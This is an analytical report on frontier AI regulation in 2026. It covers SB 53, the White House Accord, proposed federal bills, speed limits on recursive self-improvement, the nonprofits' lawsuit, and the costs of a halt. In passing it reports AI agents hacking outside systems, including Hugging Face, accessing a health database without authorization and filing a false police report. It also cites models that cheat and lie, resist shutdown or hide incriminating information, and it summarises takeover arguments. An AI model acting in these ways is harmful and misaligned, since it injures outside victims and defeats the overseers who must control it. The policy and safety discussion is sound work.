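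A rule that covers every developer does cost small companies more relative to their revenue. Suppose compliance costs each developer $20 million a year. Anthropic, which takes in about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, would spend 0.03% of its revenue. A start-up with $50 million of revenue would spend 40%.

Regulatory capture is most likely when a regulator decides who may enter the market. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled American airline routes from 1938 to 1978 and let in no new major airlines during that time. SB 53 gives California no such power. Amodei later proposed that the federal government should be able to block models that fail safety tests, which is much closer to controlling entry.

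Kahn replies to Sacks that safety rules need not destroy competition. Large restaurant chains find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that the two can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs much less than training a frontier model. A start-up might run out of money before it had a product to sell if testing delayed its first release by six months.

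### Whether SB 53 spares small companies

Amodei answered the charge in August 2026, writing on X that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leading companies down and help the smaller ones. He gave the example of SB 53, which he said completely exempts companies below $500 million.

That is slightly wrong. SB 53 has two thresholds:

- A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
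- A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates.

| Duty | Frontier developer below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
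| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Pay fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

A company below the revenue threshold can therefore have legal duties, but only if it trains a very large model. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to reach 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million of computing, so the ten-person start-up in Miller's article would almost certainly have no such duties. The price will fall as chips improve, and the law would then apply to smaller companies unless California raised the computing threshold. A state agency has to recommend updates every year.

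Amodei's main point holds, because SB 53 puts its most expensive duties on the leading companies. Even so, the maximum fine equals only about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The exemption for companies with low revenue also reduces safety. A start-up with no revenue could raise $3 billion and train a dangerous model without having to publish a safety framework.

Exempting small companies also doesn't answer Karpf's objection, because he thinks Amodei favors rules that help Anthropic against its rivals in general. He notes that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. If those cost $100 million to set up, a large rival that has neglected them would have to spend money that Anthropic has already spent. But a safety law is also meant to make careless companies catch up, so an advantage for Anthropic is not enough reason to condemn the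 law.

### Commercial reasons to want a slowdown

When Amodei and Altman backed pacing in September, some business commentators saw advantages for the labs unrelated to safety. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that the concern is sincere but argues that slower progress would also solve problems that rapid improvement has created for the labs. One is the "capability overhang", which usually means that models can already do more than people use them for. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that an expensive race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch.

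A shared slowdown could raise the leading labs' profits. Suppose each lab spends $6 billion to train a model that then earns $2 billion a month. If competition forces the labs to replace their models every four months, each model earns $8 billion, or $2 billion more than it cost to train. If they all wait eight months, each model earns $16 billion, or $10 billion more than it cost.

That extra profit depends on trailing labs not catching up with the leaders. Amodei says he would limit the best models without holding back the trailing labs, which would hurt the leaders' business. If those labs are about six months behind, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, they could catch up before the eight months were over. But Amodei also supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier, which could slow some challengers just as they became a threat.

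A long slowdown would be much harder to explain as a business strategy, because Anthropic needs to keep growing fast to meet its spending commitments. The commercial explanation therefore works best for a brief pause that applies to every close competitor.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies' signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Huang. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

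1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it hacks other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

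The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump's encouragement doesn't exempt those meetings from antitrust law.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though its text leaves open making the measures law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

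On the day of the accord's signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is a problem for the accord's first two layers, because employees can warn executives but cannot overrule them. An outside auditor and a board committee might do better, although the company chooses the auditor.

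California's SB 53 could make part of the accord enforceable. A company would risk a fine for skipping the outside audit, but only if it had included the audit in the safety framework it publishes under that law.

### What voluntary oversight lacks

Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison of invited evaluators to bank supervisors. He argues that supervisors are in banks only because the government requires it, and that banks cooperate because they fear large fines.

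| | Bank supervisors | Evaluators a lab invites |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right | A permission the lab can withdraw |
| Questions | The supervisor decides | The lab and the evaluators agree on them |
| Response to danger | Can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | Can advise the lab and publish what their agreement allows |
| Pay | A public body pays them | The lab or donors pay them |

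Karpf also worries about pay. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the lab employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the lab, and may not want to offend it. If the lab pays them as well as its own staff, they depend on it even more.

His cautionary example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors and banning them from selling most other services to the companies they audit.

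Legal power isn't enough by itself. The Federal Reserve later admitted that supervisors had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Voluntary evaluators can also do useful work, as METR did at OpenAI. Legal power matters most when a company disagrees with a finding, because only a supervisor can require the company to act on it.

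### Judging a proposal by someone who profits from it

Almost everyone who understands frontier AI well enough to propose detailed rules has a financial interest in the outcome. This includes critics of regulation such as Andreessen and Horowitz, who invest in AI start-ups that would save money under fewer rules. Ignoring everyone with a financial interest would leave few experts, so it is more useful to ask whom a proposal binds, who enforces it and what it costs its author.

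| Proposal and supporter | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Cost to the supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (Anthropic) | Mainly the largest developers | California's attorney general | Small, since it already did most of this |
| Overriding state laws (Leading the Future) | State governments | Federal courts | None; its backers' companies would have fewer rules to follow |
| White House Accord (six companies) | The signatories, morally | Nobody | Whatever each company chooses to spend |
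| Speed limit in law (Amodei) | The leading labs | A federal regulator, if Congress creates one | Possibly very large |

If a company proposes a rule that would place a heavy burden on itself, that is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't make the rule wise. A rule that requires little of the company can also be worth adopting, as SB 53 was, if it makes other companies do something useful that they had avoided.

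How much Amodei's speed limit would hold Anthropic back depends on its details. If Congress copied the 14-day limit that Anthropic already applies to itself, the company would have to change very little, while a rival without one would have to slow down. A limit strict enough to have delayed Anthropic's latest model would be a much better test of whether Amodei is willing to give up his lead.

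## Laws and lawsuits that would restrict or stop frontier development

A federal law could bind every American lab at once, so no company would have to trust its rivals to slow down. Members of Congress have proposed several such laws since the summer of 2026. The mildest would rely mainly on outside audits, and the most severe would imprison people who build superintelligence.

None of these bills has passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. President Trump could veto whatever it passes.

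| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What a company must do | Strongest power or penalty | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A model that looks dangerous | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Disclose risks, report incidents, accept outside audits | Block the model | Introduced in July, since revised |
| Shutdown bill | A government order | The government | Be able to slow or shut down its systems | Order a shutdown | Proposed in summer 2026 |
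| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Get approval first | Refuse approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use or release of a model | Commerce secretary and a federal testing center | Admit government evaluators and meet safety standards | Halt a model, limit growth in capabilities | Discussion draft |
| Amodei's outline | Very fast progress, especially by AI improving itself | The government | Assess risks, accept tests and evaluators, obey a speed limit | Block models that fail tests | An essay, not a bill |
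| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building superintelligence, or any advanced AI during a pause | New cabinet-level agency | Stop | "Corporate death penalty", up to 20 years in prison | Announced in September |

### Audits and a shutdown switch

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). On July 23 they and four colleagues introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that this version would have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

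Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, though the two are still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. Independent organizations would test the models, and the regulator could block a dangerous one. But the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to argue case by case about what counts as dangerous.

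FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the earlier draft with California's SB 53 and a similar New York law. The draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so a well-funded start-up with no sales would have had no duties, whereas SB 53 gives it a few. But the draft would have required developers to report some incidents that had not yet hurt anyone. This is an improvement, because a near miss can reveal a fault in time to fix it.

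Another bill from the summer of 2026 would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems when the government orders it. A lab can do this for a model running in data centers it controls, but not for copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. A shutdown switch is also no use until someone notices the problem. In July, OpenAI's agents were on the internet for several days before the company realized.

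### Approval before release

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could sell a model unless the government stepped in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organizations for testing.

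Licensing puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows far more about its model than a regulator does. But it delays all models, including those that turn out to be harmless.

A rule about releases also doesn't cover what a lab does internally. The July attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so OpenAI would not have needed a release license for it. The rule wouldn't cover recursive self-improvement either, since a lab could spend months using a powerful model to build the next one without selling it to anyone.

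### Government evaluators inside the companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and followed it with a discussion draft (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is its only Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

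The draft also gives new powers to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause under which CAISI could make companies obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit the inputs to development, such as computing power, and require a set level of human oversight. With these powers, it could ban fully automated AI research.

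Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. If OpenAI's agents attacked another company, for example, OpenAI would be liable even if nobody had told them to do it. This should make labs more careful about ordinary damage, but it would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because no lab could pay for the damage.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Amodei warned in September that a dangerous group of agents could appear within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the emergency power would matter more than the rest of the bill.

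### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in each lab, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development in general. The first three have close equivalents in the bills before Congress. The other two could slow a lab down even if nobody had found anything wrong with its models.

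To see why someone might want a speed limit, suppose a lab takes 12 weeks to build a new generation of models, and each generation speeds up research enough to cut the next wait by a third. The waits are then 12 weeks, 8 weeks, 5.3 weeks, 3.6 weeks and so on. Together they add up to

12 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 36 weeks,

so in theory the lab could go through any number of generations in just over eight months. In practice, shortages of chips and slow experiments would get in the way. But if a law required at least four weeks between generations, the lab would have reached only its fifth by week 36, and people would have had at least four weeks to examine each one. A lab could get around this rule by making each generation a bigger jump, so the law would have to limit capability as well as time.

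Anthropic is testing a 14-day limit on itself. Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures "first steps" that it hopes to formalize, which means it can still change them. Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause when keeping it looked expensive, so the trial is more useful for showing whether such a limit is practical than for protecting anyone.

Anthropic had asked for much less a month earlier, in a draft bill that it had been circulating to lawmakers and that *Politico* published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Amodei may have changed his mind or responded to the criticism, but the wording of a bill that Anthropic supports will be better evidence of what the company wants than an essay.

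Amodei still opposes a complete pause. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

### From a pause letter to a ban

Calls to stop development have become more sweeping. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked labs not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the labs would not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which did not yet exist, until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing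 so. The signers ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders cited both when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. It would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would go further.

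According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would also monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

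The temporary part could last a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much less ambitious agency, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010 and took another 18 months to issue its main mortgage rules. On a similar schedule, advanced AI development would stop for two and a half years.

According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), it was unclear how much support the bill would get. The bill may have allies on the right, since Bannon, like Sanders, has campaigned against data centers.

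### Whether the ban covers today's models

Critics object that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The summary defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

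Whether the first definition covers today's models depends on which humans they have to match. Current frontier models probably qualify if the comparison is with the average adult, because they are better at writing code, translating and solving mathematics problems. They still fall short of the best experts in some fields. A prosecutor arguing that the definition applies could quote Amodei's essay, which describes AI as "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain".

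The word "match" also makes the definition broad, since AI that only equals people would not usually count as superintelligence. The clause about easy modification makes it broader still, since a lab can often make a model much more capable by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer.

The objection is therefore sound for the first definition. It would also matter in court, because the Supreme Court strikes down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it threw out part of a sentencing law for this reason. But Congress could fix the problem by naming the tasks, the people to compare the AI with and the score that counts as superintelligence.

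The second definition is much less likely to cover a chatbot that people use today, but it is hard to prove that a system meets it, since nobody can safely test whether an AI system could overthrow a government. A regulator would have to infer this from narrower tests, such as whether the system can hack networks, copy itself and deceive its operators.

### Why the nonprofits are suing in California

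Four nonprofits sued five AI companies in a California state court on November 12. The best known is Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The others are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Bot Mutiny reports that Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

A negligence or product liability case usually begins after someone has been hurt, which is too late if the harm is the end of civilization. California's Unfair Competition Law is better suited to prevention because its main remedy is an injunction, a court order to stop a practice. A plaintiff has to prove only that the practice is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, not all three.

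A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law. California courts let plaintiffs base a claim on almost any statute, regulation or court-made rule, even one that gives private citizens no right to sue. In 1998, the state's Supreme Court let a private company use the law to sue stores for selling cigarettes to minors, although only prosecutors could enforce the criminal ban directly.

According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint describes five practices as unlawful:

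- recursive self-improvement
- building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that could slip out of their developers' control.

Hacking is the easiest to connect to existing law, since federal and state statutes forbid breaking into computers. But those statutes generally require a person to act knowingly, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face. The plaintiffs could reply that a company that keeps deploying such agents after several break-ins knows roughly what to expect.

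No statute forbids building artificial general intelligence, so the plaintiffs challenge it under the broader law of public nuisance, which in California covers things that harm the health or comfort of a whole community. The best precedent is a 2017 appeals court decision against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The court made them pay to clean up older houses. The AI companies also know about the danger, but lead paint had already poisoned children, while most of the harm in this case is still in the future.

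"Unfair" is vaguer, and California courts have not settled on one test for cases brought on behalf of consumers or the public. Some judges weigh the harm against the usefulness of the practice. Others require the plaintiff to point to a policy in an existing law. A third group considers whether the injury is substantial, whether it outweighs the benefits, and whether people could reasonably have avoided it. Choosing another chatbot would not protect anyone from an epidemic, so the last part of that test favors the nonprofits. But a judge would still have to weigh a possible future catastrophe against possible future cures for diseases.

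### Who may sue

Until 2004, almost anyone could sue under the law on behalf of the public. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, so they cannot sue over fear of a future catastrophe alone.

The most helpful precedent for the nonprofits is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). An association of doctors had spent staff time helping its members deal with an insurer's policy, and the California Supreme Court held that this diversion of resources could count as lost money or property. The organization must have spent the resources in response to a real threat to its mission, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. A group whose purpose is to campaign about AI will have to show that the companies' conduct forced it to spend money it would otherwise have used on something else.

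A 2024 US Supreme Court ruling helps to explain why the nonprofits chose a state court. In a case about the abortion drug mifepristone, the Court ruled that an organization cannot sue in federal court just because it has spent money opposing what the defendant does.

California's attorney general and some local prosecutors can sue more easily under the same law because they don't need to have lost anything themselves. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has already sued OpenAI under a comparable Florida law. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes that the suit also asks the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance.

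### The companies' warnings as evidence

Lawyers interviewed in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were cautious about whether anyone can sue before a disaster happens. Judges don't usually stop a business because of harm that might never occur. The nonprofits answer this objection with the companies' own words, which take up much of the opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

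| Speaker | Warning | Use to the plaintiffs | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2015 | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" | The head of OpenAI foresaw disaster | He said it months before OpenAI existed |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | About a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" | The risk is large, by Anthropic's own estimate | It covers everyone's AI, not Anthropic's next model |
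| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI could "permanently destroy humanity" | The company's researchers take the danger seriously | "Could" says nothing about how likely it is |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026 | All insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophe | No money could repair the harm | Companies list even remote risks for investors |

A court can usually consider a company's own statements as evidence against it. These statements are good evidence that the companies know about the danger, which makes it hard for them to dismiss it as science fiction. The statement in the prospectus may be the most useful, because judges prefer to award money rather than issue an injunction when money would be enough, and Anthropic has told investors that money might not be enough.

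The warnings are weaker evidence that a catastrophe is likely unless the court acts. The 25% figure is one person's judgment about the whole future of AI. It doesn't isolate the risk from the models these five companies plan to build next, which a judge would need to know. The defense can also quote Amodei, who wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

To use that defense, a company would have to produce its test results, incident reports and internal objections to show that it is making the right choices, and the nonprofits could examine them before trial. Even a case that failed could reveal information that voluntary investigations have not.

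Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. list three incidents that have already happened and so don't depend on forecasts: an attempted attack on a University of New Mexico digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These make future break-ins seem probable. But the victims were other organizations, and a judge could respond to break-ins by imposing better security rules instead of halting all development.

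If the suit succeeds mainly because executives were frank, their lawyers will tell them to be less frank. Laws such as SB 53, which require companies to publish risk assessments, would then matter more.

### Courts, legislatures and free speech

The companies will probably argue that elected politicians should decide whether to stop AI. California judges can decline to hear a case under the Unfair Competition Law if it would make them do a regulator's job or settle complicated economic policy. In 2007 an appeals court declined to decide a case about nurse staffing in care homes because a state health agency was better placed to judge.

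The nonprofits can reply that no agency licenses frontier AI, so there is none to defer to. The companies might then point to SB 53, in which the legislature chose disclosure over a ban. This isn't a complete defense, because the California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that failing to prohibit something doesn't make it lawful. A statute would protect the companies only if it clearly permitted what they are doing.

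Two of the plaintiffs, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, also signed a September letter, published by ARI (2026), that urges the Senate to give the government power to set binding safety standards. Asking for a better law is consistent with believing that the present one already applies, though the companies could fairly cite the letter as evidence that the groups know new legislation is necessary.

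A halt could also raise a free speech problem. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and another held the next year that the government can still regulate what code does. In 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida refused to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. An order against training a model because it can hack computers would be based on what the model does, so it would have a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. An order against publishing research or the code of an open-weight model would be much harder to defend.

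### What a judge could order

The law lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice. The nonprofits want the broadest order, a halt to new models at all five companies. The order would have to be clear enough to obey. For instance, it would need to specify whether an improved version of Claude counts as a new model, and whether the halt covers a small model for translating menus.

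A freeze before trial is especially unlikely. California normally requires a private plaintiff who wins a temporary injunction to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. If a one-year freeze cost Anthropic 10% of its sales, the loss would be about $6.7 billion at its third-quarter pace, and Anthropic is only one of the five companies. No advocacy group could guarantee such a sum.

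A judge who found against the companies after a trial could order something narrower, such as independent tests before each release, constant monitoring of agents, or a ban on AI research without human supervision. States have already asked for similar orders in other cases. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October and want to stop it from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values.

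Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI says it has paused training its most capable models and will not resume until it has more safeguards. It could argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary, but courts are wary of that argument because a company that stops voluntarily can start again. OpenAI also objects that policies should cover the whole industry, "not just one company". The nonprofits' suit would cover more of the industry because it names five companies, but a California judge could not bind a developer that isn't a party.

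## Whether stopping the leading companies would reduce the risk

Suppose the nonprofits won, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had to stop developing new models while everyone else could continue. The order would reduce the risk only if other developers took a long time to build the models these five would have built, or if people used a short delay well.

### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

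Their reasoning starts from how labs train models, which is by adjusting billions of numbers until the model does well at its tasks. Nobody writes the model's goals into it, and researchers can't yet read the numbers well enough to know what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. A model that pursues difficult goals has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and a superintelligence might succeed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that labs haven't yet solved problems that are far easier. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat at tasks and lie about it.

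Engineers usually solve such problems by trial and error. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasizes that Yudkowsky and Soares expect this approach would eventually work for AI too. They want people to build superintelligence in the coming decades, once people know how to control it. But they worry that the first serious failure could leave nobody alive to try again.

A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, and a country that stops alone lets others catch up. Scher and colleagues therefore want the US and China to lead a worldwide halt, which could last for decades.

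Lawfare objects that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard AI is to control, whether an uncontrolled AI would actually defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. But the case for a halt doesn't require certainty. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies a gap that matters more for policy, which is that Yudkowsky and Soares give much less argument for their claims that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe and that governments need one now.

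### What a halt would cost

Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". In his September essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI developed at full speed would soon prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total. A halt that made extinction 10 percentage points less likely would save, on average, 800 million of the 8 billion people alive. AI would take 40 years to save that many, so a halt would save more lives than it lost if it lasted less than 40 years. That limit would fall to 4 years if the halt lowered the risk by only 1 point, and to about 5 months if it lowered the risk by a tenth of a point. Two people who agree about how many lives AI would save can therefore disagree about a halt because they disagree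 about how much it would lower the risk. Counting future generations would favor a longer halt.

A halt would do less harm if companies could keep selling the models they already have. Scher and colleagues would allow this, so existing models could still help to find drugs. They would also allow specialized systems such as self-driving cars. But they admit that a halt would hurt industry and financial markets. Anthropic, for example, was counting on better models to meet its spending commitments.

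Amodei also thinks safety researchers need advanced models, and calls the current ones an "almost endless gold mine of insight". After a halt, researchers would still have those models, and would have more time to study each one. But they would not find the faults that appear only in stronger models, such as Astra's greater ability to hide incriminating information.

Some labs hope that AI models will do much of the safety research themselves, and a halt could keep them from building models good enough to do it. Scher and colleagues doubt the labs' plan because it works only if the models are already trustworthy, or if people can get useful work out of models that aren't.

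### How far behind the other developers are

The biggest problem with stopping only American companies is that developers elsewhere could carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

Several groups have measured this lag by finding the older American model that a new Chinese or open-weight model matches. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, run their own tests. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), applied Epoch's index to Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

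| Measured by | Models | Lag behind the leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 5 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

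The lag depends on the skill. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but none of them tested hacking. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's hacking ability in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did much worse than the newest frontier models.

Other Chinese models have since done better. In a test that an American lab reported in September, Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations five months earlier (House Homeland Security Committee and House committee on China, 2026).

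### How much time a US halt would gain

These figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A more useful measure for judging a halt is how long the followers would take to reach the point where the leaders stopped. If the followers are g points behind on Epoch's index and gain v points a year, they would take g/v years.

Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have been 8 points behind the frontier on average since January 2026, and estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If American labs stopped on January 1, 2027, and open-weight models gained 14 points a year, they would close the gap in 8/14 of a year, or 6.9 months, and pass the old frontier in late July. That is close to MIRI's figure of six months. scaling01's central estimates for Chinese labs are a little longer: 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai to match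 Mythos Preview's overall ability, counted from its release.

How long a halt would delay the first model that is too dangerous matters more than how soon others would match today's American models, since matching them would not be a new danger in itself. Suppose the dangerous level is 14 points above today's frontier, and American labs would reach it in 12 months without a halt.

| What the followers do | Points gained a year | Pass the old frontier | Reach the dangerous level | Delay due to the halt |
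|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 14 | Late July 2027 | After 18.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Slow down by half at once | 7 | February 2028 | After 37.7 months | 25.7 months |
| Slow down by half after passing the old frontier | 14, then 7 | Late July 2027 | After 30.9 months | 18.9 months |
| Speed up by half | 21 | Mid-May 2027 | After 12.6 months | 0.6 months |

If the leading companies were stopped, their followers might slow down because they could no longer copy them. One way to copy is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of this, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts don't think it is the only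 explanation for China's progress.

If the American models stayed on sale after a halt, the followers could still use distillation to reach the old frontier, but it would not take them much further. They would then have to make their own discoveries with less computing power, so the third row of the table is more realistic than the second. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that even without a halt, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase China's lag to as much as nine months.

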